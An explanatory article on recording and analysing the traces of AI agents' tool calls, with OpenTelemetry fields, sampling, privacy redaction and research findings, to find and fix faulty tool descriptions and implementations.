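# Using Monitoring Data from AI Agents to Improve Their Tools

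## Agents, tools and the records they leave

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, calls software to carry it out, reads the result and repeats until the task ends. The pieces of software it calls are its tools. One tool might search a set of files, while another looks up a customer's order or sends an email. Recording these runs is common practice, according to *Taxi* (2026), a paper on analysing large collections of them. A developer can use the records to find out why one run went wrong. Records from many runs can also reveal a fault in a tool, such as a vague instruction or an error message the agent can't act on. The tool's maintainer can then fix it for all later runs.

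### One run, step by step

One example is a refund task that Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) built for an experiment in *Agent System Operations*. A customer has two orders on file and wants a refund for one of them.

The request goes first to the harness, the software around the model that runs the loop. The harness assembles the model's input from its standing instructions, the customer's message and a description of every available tool. The model can only produce text, so a tool call is text in a fixed format that gives the tool's name and the values for its parameters. The first call might look up the customer's orders. The harness recognises the format and passes the call to the tool, which runs its code and returns two order records. The harness adds these to the input and runs the model again. The model might next call a tool to fetch the refund policy, then another to mark an order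 as refunded, which returns a confirmation. The loop stops when the model produces an answer for the customer that contains no tool call.

Nobody writes out an agent's steps beforehand. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026) describes an agent as a program in the form of a loop whose length, cost and path are unknown until it runs. *Writing effective tools for agents*, a guide published in September 2025 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of a user who asks whether to bring an umbrella. The agent might call a weather tool, answer from general knowledge or ask where the user is. When debugging ordinary software, an engineer can often reproduce a fault by repeating the input, but an agent may do something else the second time, and then the record of the original run is the only evidence of what happened.

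### The two parts of a tool

A tool consists of a description and an implementation. The description is the name, parameter list and usage notes, which the agent reads before it calls the tool. The implementation is the code that runs when the tool is called, and it produces the result or error that the agent reads afterwards. *AT-AT* (Ravichandran, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Netflix, uses this difference in timing as the basis for improving tools.

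If a refund tool's description names a parameter only "id", the model has to guess, before the tool's code runs, whether to supply an order number or a customer number. Clearer wording would prevent the mistake. Other problems begin only after the code runs. Ravichandran and colleagues describe a telecom tool that returns how much data a phone line has used and the limit of its plan. The agent must subtract one from the other to find out whether the customer has run out. A revised implementation also returns the remaining data, so the agent no longer has to calculate it. Tool results stay in the model's input for later steps, so an unhelpful result can keep causing problems well after the call.

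A maintainer needs to know at what point a run went wrong, because the right fix depends on it. Rewording the tool's description won't help if the result is missing a figure, and a better error message won't help if the agent never chose the tool.

### Where tools live

Some tools are part of the harness, along with the system prompt (the standing instructions) and the code that manages the loop. A coding agent's functions for reading and writing files are usually built in this way. Other tools run on servers that somebody else maintains. Agents often connect to these through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*).

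A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server supplies a list of its tools. Under the MCP specification, each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which formally defines the parameters the tool accepts. When the model selects a tool, the application that runs the agent sends the call to the server and returns the result to the model. Since the July 2026 version, each request has been self-contained. It carries the protocol version and the identity of the calling application, and any copy of the server can answer it. When announcing that version, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. This figure indicates wide use, but it is not a count of users because it includes repeated automatic installations.

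### The vocabulary of monitoring

Engineers had terms for this kind of recording before agents existed. Telemetry is the data that a running system emits about its own operation. Observability is how well someone can work out the causes of the system's behaviour from that data. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* describes it as understanding a system from outside by asking questions about it. OpenTelemetry is an open project that provides a standard way for programs to emit telemetry. Four more terms from its primer recur in work on agents.

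| Term | Meaning | In the refund task |
|---|---|---|
| Log | A timestamped message from one component, which may have no link to any particular request | A line reporting that a refund call lacked a required field |
| Span | One timed step, with details attached | The call to the refund tool |
| Trace | The ordered record of one run, consisting of spans | Everything from the customer's message to the final answer |
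| Metric | A number that sums up many events over a period | The share of refund calls that failed this week |

A sample log from Wang and colleagues shows why the trace matters most for finding causes. In this variant of the refund task, several agents divide the work. One agent checks the policy and outputs a field named "reason", but the next step requires "refund_reason_code". The log records a warning and, about a third of a second later, an error when the refund service rejects a call because the reason code is missing. Someone who read only the error would start by inspecting the refund call, but a trace that links the two events leads back to the policy step, where the mismatch began.

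The same vocabulary applies to agents with little change. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI software, each agent invocation, model call and tool call becomes a span, as *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) explains. But an agent's trace has to hold more than a web service's. Programmers fix the form of messages between ordinary services in advance, whereas a model writes new messages at each step, and a trace that omits their text is little help in explaining what the agent did. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) adds that older formats do not fully capture details such as the passages an agent retrieved, the items in its memory or its stated reasons for a call.

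### Calls that succeed and tasks that fail

Conventional monitoring checks for crashes, errors and delays, but an agent can fail a customer without causing any of them. If the model in the refund task picks the wrong one of the two orders, every call still succeeds, because the tool finds that order, updates it and returns a confirmation.

MCP results include a flag that marks errors, but the flag does not show whether a result answers the user's question. In a sample from the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification, a tool returns the weather in New York with the error flag set to false. The flag would also be false if the user had asked about Boston. Steinder and Franke similarly point out that HTTP 200, the code a web server uses to report success, is no evidence that the answer was correct.

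Even before agents, software could run without failing and still do the wrong thing. OpenTelemetry's primer describes a web shop that is always up but does not always put the black shoes in the cart when a customer clicks on them. With agents, the mistake can also be in the order or meaning of calls that are each valid. Wang and colleagues give two examples. In one, a patient asks to move an appointment but keep the old one until a new slot is certain, and the agent cancels first and then finds no slot. In the other, an expenses agent classifies a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and pays for it. Because these cases are constructed, they show that such failures are possible but not how common they are.

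Wang and colleagues ran 32 tasks three times each and planted a wrong decision in 72 of the 96 runs, for instance by having the agent select the other order or skip the policy check. When nobody intervened, 25.0% of the runs ended in the correct state. When the agent learned at the end that it had failed and could try to repair the damage, the figure rose to 99.0%. The share of runs free of unsafe operations stayed at 50.0%, because the agent had already done things like changing the wrong order before it made the repair. A check of the final state alone would have passed nearly every run in which repair was allowed. The tasks were small and the faults artificial, but the results are a good reason to keep the whole trace and not only the outcome.

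Such faults are harder to find when the failure comes much later. Steinder and Franke describe a stale memory item at step 3 that causes a failure at step 18. Other faults can't be seen in any single run. *Taxi* mentions agents that take the same unnecessary step in thousands of separate runs, which may all succeed but each cost a little more than they should.

### From record to repair

Improving a tool with monitoring data is a cycle of four steps: recording runs, diagnosing what went wrong in them, redesigning the tool and testing the new version. The new version then produces new records, which can be used to repeat the cycle.

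Anthropic's guide describes the whole cycle. Developers run agents on realistic tasks and record measures such as the number of calls, the number of errors and the amount of text the model processes. They read the traces to see where agents get stuck, revise the tool, and test the revision on held-out tasks, which were not used in the redesign. In one example from the guide, Anthropic's engineers noticed after launching a web search tool that Claude was adding "2025" to queries that did not need it, which biased the search results. They corrected this by improving the tool's description.

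Testing has to be part of the cycle because agents vary from run to run, so one success after a change could be luck. A tool can also fit the tasks in the records so closely that it does no better on others, and testing on held-out tasks guards against that. People can diagnose problems and edit the tools themselves, or leave both to an optimiser, a program that edits tools based on traces.

Wang and colleagues divide the operation of agents differently, into monitoring, anomaly detection, root cause localisation and resolution. Much of the early work is the same, but by resolution they mainly mean rescuing the current run, for example by returning the agent to a saved state and letting it try again. Redesigning a tool helps only later runs.

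### Origins

The practice of recording what agents do comes from software operations, where engineers trace a single request through the many small services behind a website. *AgentOps* (Dong, Lu and Zhu, 2024) proposed an equivalent for agents, modelled on DevOps, the practice of joining software development with the running of the software. It surveyed existing tools, including a product also called AgentOps, and criticised most of them for concentrating on prompts and model statistics and giving limited support for observing an agent's goals, plans and tools. The practice of redesigning tools comes more from research on coding agents. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "agent-computer interface" for the commands an agent can use and the form in which the computer responds. They kept the model fixed, inspected its behaviour for difficulties and changed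 the commands. GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% of 300 software repair tasks with their interface, against 11.0% with an ordinary Linux shell. (The paper's headline gain of 10.7 percentage points uses a weaker baseline, a shell agent without a worked example in its input.) Anthropic's 2025 guide then combined records, redesign and held-out tests in one procedure for tools in general.

The SWE-agent figures come from a model that newer ones have long surpassed, and their lesson is open to dispute. One successor listed in *SWE-MILE* (2026), mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a general command line, so specialised commands may matter less for a capable model. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) argues instead that such interfaces are a stopgap and that developers should redesign the underlying software for machine callers.

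### Why change the tool and leave the agent alone

An agent's owner can try to improve it by training the model, rewriting the prompt or reworking the harness. A tool provider, the party that maintains a tool, often has none of these options. An MCP server, for example, may receive calls from agents in many organisations, with different models and harnesses, none of which the provider controls. But the provider can change the tool, and each change reaches every agent that calls it. Ravichandran and colleagues therefore hold the agents fixed and aim to find the tool descriptions and code that give the highest expected success across a population of agents and tasks.

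That reach is also the main risk, because a bad edit spreads as widely as a good one. A change that improves average performance can still make some agents perform worse. Anthropic found that even moving a service's name from the start to the end of a tool's name affected its test results, and that the effect differed between models.

The provider also sees only part of a run. *ExecWeave* (2026) notes that with one MCP monitoring product, the operations of the calling application and the server can each be observed, but nobody sees the whole run unless both sides pass along the context that links their records. In the refund task, a provider without that link has only the order number it received and the confirmation it sent. Whoever runs the agent has the customer's message, which would reveal that it was the wrong order.

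## Deciding what to record

A record of the refund task could range from a list of tool names and times to every word the model read and wrote. Developers have to choose what to record before anything goes wrong, because they can't later recover a field they didn't save. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI give them a common list of fields to choose from. By default, the conventions leave out the text of messages, tool arguments and tool results. An experiment from August 2026 suggests that an analyst often can't find where a failure began without some of that text.

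### How a tool call becomes a record

Spans come from instrumentation, code that emits a span each time a certain operation runs. Developers usually install it as a library for their harness. A library can miss tools that run in the application's own code, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends adding spans for those calls by hand.

The span for an agent invocation has the operation name `invoke_agent`, as set out in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. A model call usually has the name `chat`, and a tool call has `execute_tool`. Every span carries the identifier of its trace, an identifier of its own and, unless it is the first, the identifier of its parent. In the refund task the agent span would be the parent of all the others:

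```
invoke_agent refund_assistant         9.4 s
  chat model-a                        1.8 s   output: call to lookup_orders
  execute_tool lookup_orders          0.3 s
  chat model-a                        2.1 s   output: call to get_refund_policy
  execute_tool get_refund_policy      0.2 s
  chat model-a                        2.4 s   output: call to refund_order
  execute_tool refund_order           0.6 s
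  chat model-a                        1.9 s   output: answer to the customer
```

The tool spans sit alongside the model calls, not inside them, because the harness runs a tool only after the model's output has ended. The same call identifier appears in the model's output, in the tool span, and next to the result in the next model call's input, so an analyst can follow one call from request to result even when the model requested several tools at once.

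The timings alone are useful. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* opens with an agent that takes 45 seconds to answer a simple question. The cause could be the model, a slow tool or a loop of retries, and a list like the one above would show which.

### Required, recommended and opt-in fields

The conventions give each field a requirement level. A conditionally required field must be present when its condition holds. For example, an error type is required when an error occurs. An opt-in field is recorded only if someone turns it on. The main fields have the following levels.

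| Level | Agent span | Model-call span | Tool span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required | Operation name, model provider | Operation name, model provider | Operation name |
| Conditionally required | Agent name and version, conversation identifier, requested model, error type | Conversation identifier, requested model, error type | Error type |
| Recommended | Token counts, model that responded | Token counts, model that responded, reason the output ended, settings such as temperature | Tool name, description and type, call identifier |
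| Opt-in | Input messages | System instructions, input and output messages, list of available tools | Arguments, result |

(A token is the unit of text, often part of a word, in which models read, write and charge.)

A tool span with only the required fields would show that some tool ran and for how long. The recommended fields let a maintainer count calls and failures for each tool. The maintainer needs the opt-in arguments to learn details such as which order the agent tried to refund.

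The list of available tools is also not recorded by default because it can be large. The tool span holds the description of only the tool that ran, so without the list, the data won't include the descriptions of the tools the agent didn't choose. Those descriptions matter when the agent picked the wrong tool or none at all. A team could save space by storing each version of the list once and putting only its identifier on the spans.

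### One record, field by field

Suppose the customer wants a refund for a lamp, order 1042, but the agent refunds order 1047, a kettle. The record of the refund call might look like this, with invented values and OpenTelemetry's names for the AI-specific fields.

| Field | Value | What an analyst can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Trace identifier | `5b8e` (shortened) | Which run the call belongs to |
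| Span identifier | `c41d` | How to refer to this exact step |
| Parent span identifier | `02aa` | Which agent invocation the call belongs to |
| Span name | `execute_tool refund_order` | What the step was, at a glance |
| Span kind | `INTERNAL` | The application recorded the step as its own work, not as a request to a remote service |
| Start and end | 14:02:07.3 to 14:02:07.9 | The tool took 0.6 seconds and ran after the policy lookup |
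| Status | Unset (the default) | The code reported no error |
| `error.type` | Absent | There is no class of error to count |
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | `execute_tool` | The span belongs in counts of tool calls |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | `refund_order` | Which tool to inspect |
| `gen_ai.tool.type` | `function` | The agent generated the parameters and the application ran the code |
| `gen_ai.tool.description` | "Refunds an order by id" | The wording that the agent had read before the call |
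| `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | `call_83` | Which model output requested the call, and which later input contains the result |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` (opt-in) | `{"id": "1047"}` | The agent supplied order 1047 |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.result` (opt-in) | `{"id": "1047", "item": "kettle", "status": "refunded"}` | The tool refunded that order, and the agent could have noticed the word "kettle" afterwards |

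Even this full record doesn't reveal the mistake. The arguments show order 1047, but only the customer's message, which is in the input of the model call, shows that it should have been 1042. An analyst who reads both spans can see that the tool ran correctly on the arguments it received and that the wrong order number was chosen earlier.

The error message that an agent reads after a failed call is the main evidence for anyone who wants to improve that message, but the tool span may not include it. OpenTelemetry defines the result field for successful calls, and `error.type` holds a broad class such as `timeout`, with few distinct values so that programs can count them. The message itself may appear only in the next model call's input messages, which are opt-in.

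### An unfinished standard

These conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, reported that the conventions had "Development" status in May 2026 and listed changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. For instance, version 1.39 added conventions for MCP, and version 1.41 required tool span names to include the tool's name.

The project moved the conventions to their own repository in June, according to Wang (2026) in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post for the software vendor TrueFoundry. They were still in Development there and had no official release as of 21 August. OpenTelemetry's official notice, *Moved*, confirms the move. The field levels given above predate the move and may change again. Field names are also worth checking against the official list, OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, because Business Tech Navigator names a field, `gen_ai.tool.status`, that doesn't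 appear there.

Renamed fields are the practical problem for analysts. Version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, but OpenTelemetry tells the makers of older instrumentation to keep emitting the old names unless the user switches to the new ones. Two agents in the same company may therefore use different names for the same thing. A search for the new name returns nothing from the older agent, and a chart built on that search shows a zero that can be mistaken for a good result.

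### Which fields reveal where a failure began

In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) measured how much of a record a language model needs to trace a failure back to its origin. They generated 312 synthetic traces in which a chain of components, such as planning, memory, retrieval and a tool call, has to update a particular ticket, document or order. They planted a fault in 216 of the traces by having one component pass on a reference to the wrong record. The reference is valid, so nothing breaks at first. Several steps later, the workflow looks it up, successfully updates the wrong record and fails a final check. The other 96 traces have no fault.

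Five models read the traces and had to decide whether a fault was present and at which step it began. For the first decision Zhu and Pu report F1, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of traces labelled faulty that really are faulty, and recall is the share of faulty traces that the model labels as such. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. A model that labelled every trace faulty would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 69.2% (216/312). Its F1 would be 81.8%, so scores near that level show little skill.

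Zhu and Pu then showed the models the same traces with different fields left in. The ranges below run from the weakest model to the strongest.

| Version of the trace | What it keeps | Detection F1 | Correct originating step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Everything except the answers | 99.3–100% | 33.8–97.2% |
| Metadata | Step identities, statuses, links, tool names and arguments | 99.5–100% | At most 0.5% |
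| OpenTelemetry-compatible | Fields with a direct generic equivalent in the conventions | 99.5–100% | At most 0.5% |
| Content-redacted | Identities, types, statuses and links, with one marker in place of every value | 78.9–100% | At most 0.5% |
| Structural | Step numbers, types, statuses and links | 82.7–100% | 0% |

A sixth version, modelled on a related convention called OpenInference, used the same fields as the OpenTelemetry one and did no better. With full traces, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each found 97.2% of the origins, while Qwen 3.7 Max found 33.8%. With the OpenTelemetry-compatible version, 99.0% of the models' answers identified the symptom, the update of the wrong record, instead of the origin.

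The high detection scores may not carry over to the refund task. Every faulty trace in the experiment ends with a failed check, which the models could see in the record. The refund task has no such check unless somebody builds one, and the metadata for an incorrect refund that went through would look the same as the metadata for a correct one.

The low scores for the OpenTelemetry-compatible version suggest a problem with relying on the defaults more than with OpenTelemetry itself, because Zhu and Pu kept a conservative subset of fields for it. A developer who turns on the opt-in message fields would record much more, including what the model wrote when it chose a record.

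In a second test, on 216 of the traces, they removed one group of fields at a time.

| Group removed | What the group holds | Correct originating step |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 40.3–100% |
| Decision content | The reference that a component selected | 0% |
| Provenance | The registry that links references to records, and retrieved documents | 9.0–66.0% |
| Links between steps | Parent steps, dependencies and sources of memory items | 56.2–100% |
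| Tool inputs and state | Inputs, arguments, results and memory operations | 81.2–100% |
| Checks | Expected and actual values | 39.6–99.3% |
| Final status | Statuses and error text | 41.0–100% |

Identity fields, such as the name and type of each component, also mattered. The models found 86.1–100% of origins with only identity, decision content, provenance and checks, but 5.6–61.8% when Zhu and Pu removed identity from that set.

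Part of the collapse in accuracy when decision content is removed comes from the experiment's design. The faulty traces form 108 pairs, and the two traces in each pair differ only in where the wrong reference enters. Without the decision content they are identical, so no method could name the right step in more than half of the traces. The models scored zero rather than close to half because they nearly always chose the later step at which the workflow looked up the reference.

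More surprisingly, four of the five models did as well or better without tool inputs and results. Zhu and Pu suggest that more detail about later steps can draw a model away from the origin of the fault. This is not enough reason for tool maintainers to stop recording inputs and results, because all the planted faults in the main experiment are wrong references. None is a confusing error message or a figure missing from a result. Maintainers most want to find those faults, and only the results would show them.

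A small second experiment with a different planted fault showed the same pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol found 92.0% of 25 origins with full traces and none without decision content. But these numbers may not carry over well to real agents. On 218 public traces of failures that nobody had planted, the five models found the decisive step in only 9.6–24.3% of cases with full records, and in none with the content redacted. Recording the content seems to be necessary but far from sufficient, and much of the remaining difficulty lies in the methods for attributing failures.

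Zhu and Pu built cases in which the visible fields fitted two origins equally well, so the only correct answer was that the evidence was insufficient. When the record was sparse, no model chose one origin over the other. When it was rich but still ambiguous, Claude Opus 5 chose one in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4%, GPT-5.5 in 87.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max in all of them. Telling the models to rule out the alternatives first lowered the rate to 0% for Claude Opus 5, 13.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 38.9% for GPT-5.5, but didn't change it for the other two. It also made GPT-5.6 Sol decline more questions that it could have answered (34.0%, up from 24.3%). A team that records many fields but leaves out the decisive one may therefore get confident diagnoses of the wrong step.

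### Full content or metadata

OpenTelemetry describes three ways to handle content. The default is to record none. A team can also record the full text on the spans, which suits test environments where volumes are small and privacy rules don't prohibit storing it. For production, when volume or sensitivity is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text separately and recording only a reference on the span.

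Recording every model call's input in full stores the same text many times, because each input contains the whole conversation up to that point. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the twentieth call has an input of 20,000 tokens, and recording all twenty inputs takes 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 210,000 tokens, about ten times the length of the conversation. A system could instead store each message once, in separate storage, and record references to it, but the conventions don't yet define a common way to write those references, so each team has to invent its own. An earlier design emitted a separate event for every message, which Greptime says flooded long conversations with events that were painful to query.

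Truncating messages also saves space, and the conventions allow instrumentation to do it. However, the record then no longer matches what the model read. If the agent missed a line near the end of a long search result, an analyst with a shortened copy cannot tell that the line was there.

Recording a few structured fields may be better than recording all the text or none. The small set of fields that worked in *TelemetrySuffBench* covers who acted, what they selected, where the selection came from and what the final check expected. For the refund task, these would be the name of the step, the chosen order number, the list of orders returned by the lookup, and a comparison of the refunded order with the one the customer asked for. However, a developer has to know beforehand which selections matter, and an unexpected failure will often involve one that nobody thought to record.

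The outcome of each run is also worth recording. The conventions have fields for an evaluation's name, score, label and explanation, but other software has to do the evaluation. If the outcome is stored with the trace, a maintainer can find the refund runs in which every call succeeded but the customer got the wrong refund.

### Versions and links

A maintainer who changes a tool on Tuesday needs to know which version each of Tuesday's runs used. The OpenTelemetry field list has an entry for the agent's version but none for the tool's. The tool's recorded description helps if its wording changed, but not if only the implementation did. The simplest remedy is to record the code's release number in a custom field on each tool span. Without it, the maintainer can't rule out that a drop in failures after a release came from calls to the old version that happened to succeed.

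Models also change, sometimes without the agent's owner doing anything. The conventions therefore separate the model the application requested from the model that responded. In OpenTelemetry's sample values, the requested model is `gpt-4` and the responding model is `gpt-4-0613`, a dated version. If failures rise on a day when the responding model changes, the tool may not be the cause. Settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is, belong in the record for the same reason.

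When several agents or organisations take part in a run, they all need to record the same trace identifier. The MCP conventions define one span for the calling application, one for the server, and a standard way to pass the identifiers between them. They also define measures of the operation's duration on each side, so a tool provider can tell whether a delay arose in the tool or on the way to it. Wang warns in a TrueFoundry post that not every MCP implementation emits these spans. A conversation identifier connects separate runs in one session, such as a refund request and the customer's complaint ten minutes later.

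Links of this kind show the order of events and what called what. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, removing them hurt diagnosis less than removing decision content or provenance, so a trace with every link but no content would still leave the cause of many failures unknown.

### Sampling

Busy systems often keep only a sample of their traces. A program can decide whether to record a run when it starts, or wait until it has ended. Deciding early takes fewer resources, but the program can use only the information available at that point. OpenTelemetry lists the fields that should be available for the decision when a span begins. For a model call, they include the operation, the provider and the requested model. For a tool call, it lists only the operation name, so a rule such as "keep every refund" may need extra work.

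If a team waits until a run ends to decide whether to keep its record, it can keep every run that contains an error. It would still discard the kettle refund, which produced no error. The team therefore also needs a random sample of the runs that seem to have succeeded, large enough to be likely to include rare faults. If a fault occurs in a share *p* of *N* runs and the system keeps a random share *s* of them, the chance of keeping at least one example is 1 − (1 − *ps*)^*N*. With 10,000 runs a week and a fault in one run out of 1,000, a 1% sample has about a 10% chance of containing the fault, and a 10% sample has a 63% chance.

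Uneven sampling also distorts rates. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 runs fail, and a team keeps all the failures but only a tenth of the successes. The store then holds 50 failures and 95 successes, so dividing failures by stored runs gives a failure rate of 34%, when the true rate is 5%. The team can avoid this by computing its metrics before it discards anything or by giving each kept success a weight of ten.

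Whichever rule a team picks should apply to whole traces, because a sample of individual tool calls might include the failed refund but leave out the lookup where the mistake began.

### Retention and the cost of reading

OpenTelemetry sets no retention period. Before teams turn on content recording, Wang advises them to write a policy that covers which environments may capture content, what to filter, where the data may go, how long to keep it and who may retrieve it.

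How long to keep a record depends partly on how it will be used to improve tools. A maintainer needs the content of old runs until the redesigned tool has passed its tests, and perhaps for some weeks after the release in case a rare fault turns up. Counts, timings and versions take little space and reveal less than the content does, so a team can keep them for much longer and use them to compare releases. The law may also set a minimum period for some logs. Developers copy interesting traces into test sets, and those copies remain after the originals expire unless the retention policy covers them too.

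Storing traces costs money, and so does having a language model read them. Zhu and Pu estimate that repeating their whole experiment would cost about 2,400 US dollars in model charges. That is about 4.3 cents for each of its roughly 56,000 scored cases, which used short synthetic traces. At that price, diagnosing every run in a system with a million runs a month would cost about 43,000 dollars a month, which is a strong reason to read only a sample.

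### What the records reveal about people

The fields that help diagnose a failure can also expose private information about the customer. An order lookup may return a name, an address and a list of purchases. A search query can reveal an illness or a legal problem, and an agent may mistakenly put a password in an argument. OpenTelemetry warns that arguments and results may contain sensitive information, and that input and output messages are "likely" to. Metadata can be sensitive too. For example, the name of a tool that books appointments at a fertility clinic can reveal that a customer is seeking treatment, even if its arguments aren't recorded.

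Redaction has to cover every place a value appears. The customer's address might be in the result of the lookup, in the arguments of the next call and in the input of every model call after that. OpenTelemetry's design for separate storage includes a hook, a developer-supplied function that can alter messages before they are stored. If the instrumentation also writes the messages to the span, it should write the altered version. The arguments and results on the tool spans are separate copies, so they need to be redacted too.

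OpenTelemetry's guidance is that the hook should run whether or not the system samples the trace. Unless its hook applies the same sampling rule, a team that keeps 1% of its traces might therefore store every customer's messages without realizing it.

Redaction can also happen later in the pipeline. *Datadog Agent Observability natively supports OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions* (Eom, Groves and colleagues) describes pipelines whose processors redact data before it leaves the customer's network. This protects against exposure to the monitoring vendor, but by then the raw text has passed through the customer's own systems.

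It is difficult to hide a person's identity in a trace without also hiding the fault. Zhu and Pu redacted traces by replacing every value with the same marker, and the models could then hardly ever find the fault's origin. Another method is to give each value its own consistent substitute, so that order 1047 becomes "order B" wherever it appears. An analyst could still see that the lookup returned orders A and B, that the customer's message referred to A and that the agent refunded B. Zhu and Pu did not test this method, but it would preserve the kind of link that their results show to be important. It protects people less than deletion does, since a distinctive pattern of purchases can identify someone without a name.

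Restricting access to conversation text helps protect sensitive details that redaction misses. If that text is stored separately, most engineers can work with spans and metrics, and only a few people need permission to open a conversation. The agent's operator can also pass a trace identifier to a tool provider, which links their records without revealing the customer's messages, as long as the operator keeps control of its own records.

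Some questions can be answered without anyone reading individual records. In December 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system for studying how people use its Claude models. A model first summarises each conversation, and software groups the summaries by similarity. A model then describes each group, with instructions to leave out private details, and the system removes groups that are too small. Analysts see only the groups. Applied to tool calls, the same approach could show a provider that thousands of agents look up the same order twice, which might be reason enough to change the tool. It could not show at which step a particular refund went wrong. A system must also process the raw text to produce the groups, so the provider would still have to decide how to store that text and who can access it.

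## Finding the cause of failures in the records

An analyst looking for faulty tools has to find a single cause among thousands of records. Counts are the easiest place to start, because a program can compute them from metadata without anyone reading a conversation. The analyst can use them to choose which tools to inspect, but can seldom tell from them why those tools cause trouble. To find out, the analyst has to read traces, search the other records for the same pattern, and rule out causes other than the tool.

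### Counts for each tool

According to Anthropic, many redundant calls may mean that a tool returns too little per page, and many invalid-parameter errors may mean that the tool's description is unclear or needs better examples. But both patterns can have other causes.

| Pattern | Possible fault in the tool | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Many calls to one tool in a run | Small pages, or results that omit something the agent needs | A task that covers many items |
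| The same call repeated unchanged | An error message that doesn't say what to change | Automatic retries by the harness, or an agent waiting for a job to finish |
| Many invalid parameters | An unclear description | One model that often writes malformed calls |
| Many tokens per result | Fields that no agent uses | Very broad queries, or a task that needs all the data |
| Long running times | Slow code | An overloaded server or network |
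| Hardly any calls | A description that doesn't say what the tool is for | No task that needed it |

Comparing agents that use the same tools can help narrow down why calls fail. *Taxi* does this for 10,515 runs in which four models reviewed warnings from software that scans code for security flaws. Gemini 3 Pro wrote malformed calls in 303 steps and DeepSeek R1 in 245. About half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's failed steps were searches that found nothing, while the two Gemini models mostly ran into file-size limits and missing paths. A single error total for each tool would not show these differences. The tool is the likelier cause if every model makes the same mistake with it. If only one does, the maintainer should look at that model first, although a clearer tool description might still help it.

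A high failure rate also matters less if agents rarely use the tool. Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis*, divided tasks into subtasks, most of which correspond to one tool call, and computed two numbers for each:

failure rate = times the subtask failed / times it appeared

frequency = times the subtask appeared / all subtasks

Multiplying the share of subtasks that reach a point by the failure rate there gives the share of all subtasks that fail at that point. Suppose agents make 1,000 calls. A tool that receives 1% of them and fails 30% of the time accounts for 3 failures, while one that receives 40% and fails 5% of the time accounts for 20. The second tool is better to fix first, unless a failure of the first does much more harm.

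Error counts miss most of the failures that ruin a task. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) examined 170 failed runs and labelled the step from which each never recovered. The reported percentages imply that this step was an invalid tool call in only one run, probably because an agent can read the error and correct the call. In 52 runs, the agent misinterpreted a tool's output at that step. Misinterpreting output raises no error, so error counts would not include it.

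### Reading traces

Barke and colleagues first marked every step in each trace at which the agent stopped making progress toward a correct outcome, including mistakes it later corrected. They then looked for the earliest failure from which it did not recover. Marking everything first helps because most long runs contain several failures. In 44 runs of Magentic-One, a system in which several agents share web and file tasks, they marked 295 failures, or nearly seven per run.

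The most visible failure in a run is often not the cause. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends attributing a failed run to the first upstream failure that the trace can support, not the last visible error. The trace may not support any attribution, because Zhu and Pu found that a record can show a failure without containing the information an analyst needs to find its origin.

Agents can help find the cause of failures by explaining their difficulties. Anthropic suggests instructing test agents to write out their reasoning and feedback before each tool call, and reports that the agents notice contradictory descriptions and confusing parameters. It also warns that what agents omit from their feedback can matter more than what they include.

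An agent knows about a tool only what it has read, so its feedback can miss bugs. *Taxi* describes a search tool that silently treated valid search patterns as if they matched nothing. The agents read that there were no matches, tried something else and often finished the task. They had no way to tell that the tool was broken, so asking them for feedback would not have revealed the bug. An agent also may not know the correct answer or the best way to reach it, and its stated reason for a call may differ from the actual cause. An analyst can treat an agent's complaint as a lead, then check it against the arguments and results in the trace.

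Reading traces carefully is slow. Barke and colleagues spent 20 to 24 minutes on an average trace, or 62.5 hours for all 170. Most teams still rely on people to check their agents, according to *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of practitioners, conducted between April and November 2025. Of the 31 respondents who reported how they evaluate a deployed agent, 74% used human checks, 52% used an LLM judge (a language model that grades answers or traces) and 42% used fixed rules. Respondents could choose more than one method.

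Every interviewed team that used an LLM judge also had people review the results. In some teams, the judge scored its confidence in each response, and experts checked the low-scoring ones and a random sample of the rest. Checking only some responses saves time, and the random sample can catch some of the judge's errors.

The sample is small and came partly through the researchers' professional networks. The figures also concern checking outputs, which takes less work than tracing a bad output to its cause. In the survey, 68% of the deployed agents ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, so a reviewer could read a whole run quickly. Reading whole runs is impractical for the agents in *Taxi*, which can run for hours or days.

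### Searching many traces at once

*Taxi* presents a system that stores every step of every run in one database. For each step, the system computes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text so that similar steps have similar numbers. The k-means algorithm uses these embeddings to sort the steps into a set number of groups. A language model then reads a small sample from each group and names the group. New steps join the nearest existing group, so the language model doesn't have to read them.

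The groups can be misleading, for instance when a long block of code dominates a step's embedding. To correct them, a coding agent can read typical and unusual members of each group, then split groups that mix different activities and merge duplicates. Agents' behaviour can also change over time, so old groups may fit new runs badly.

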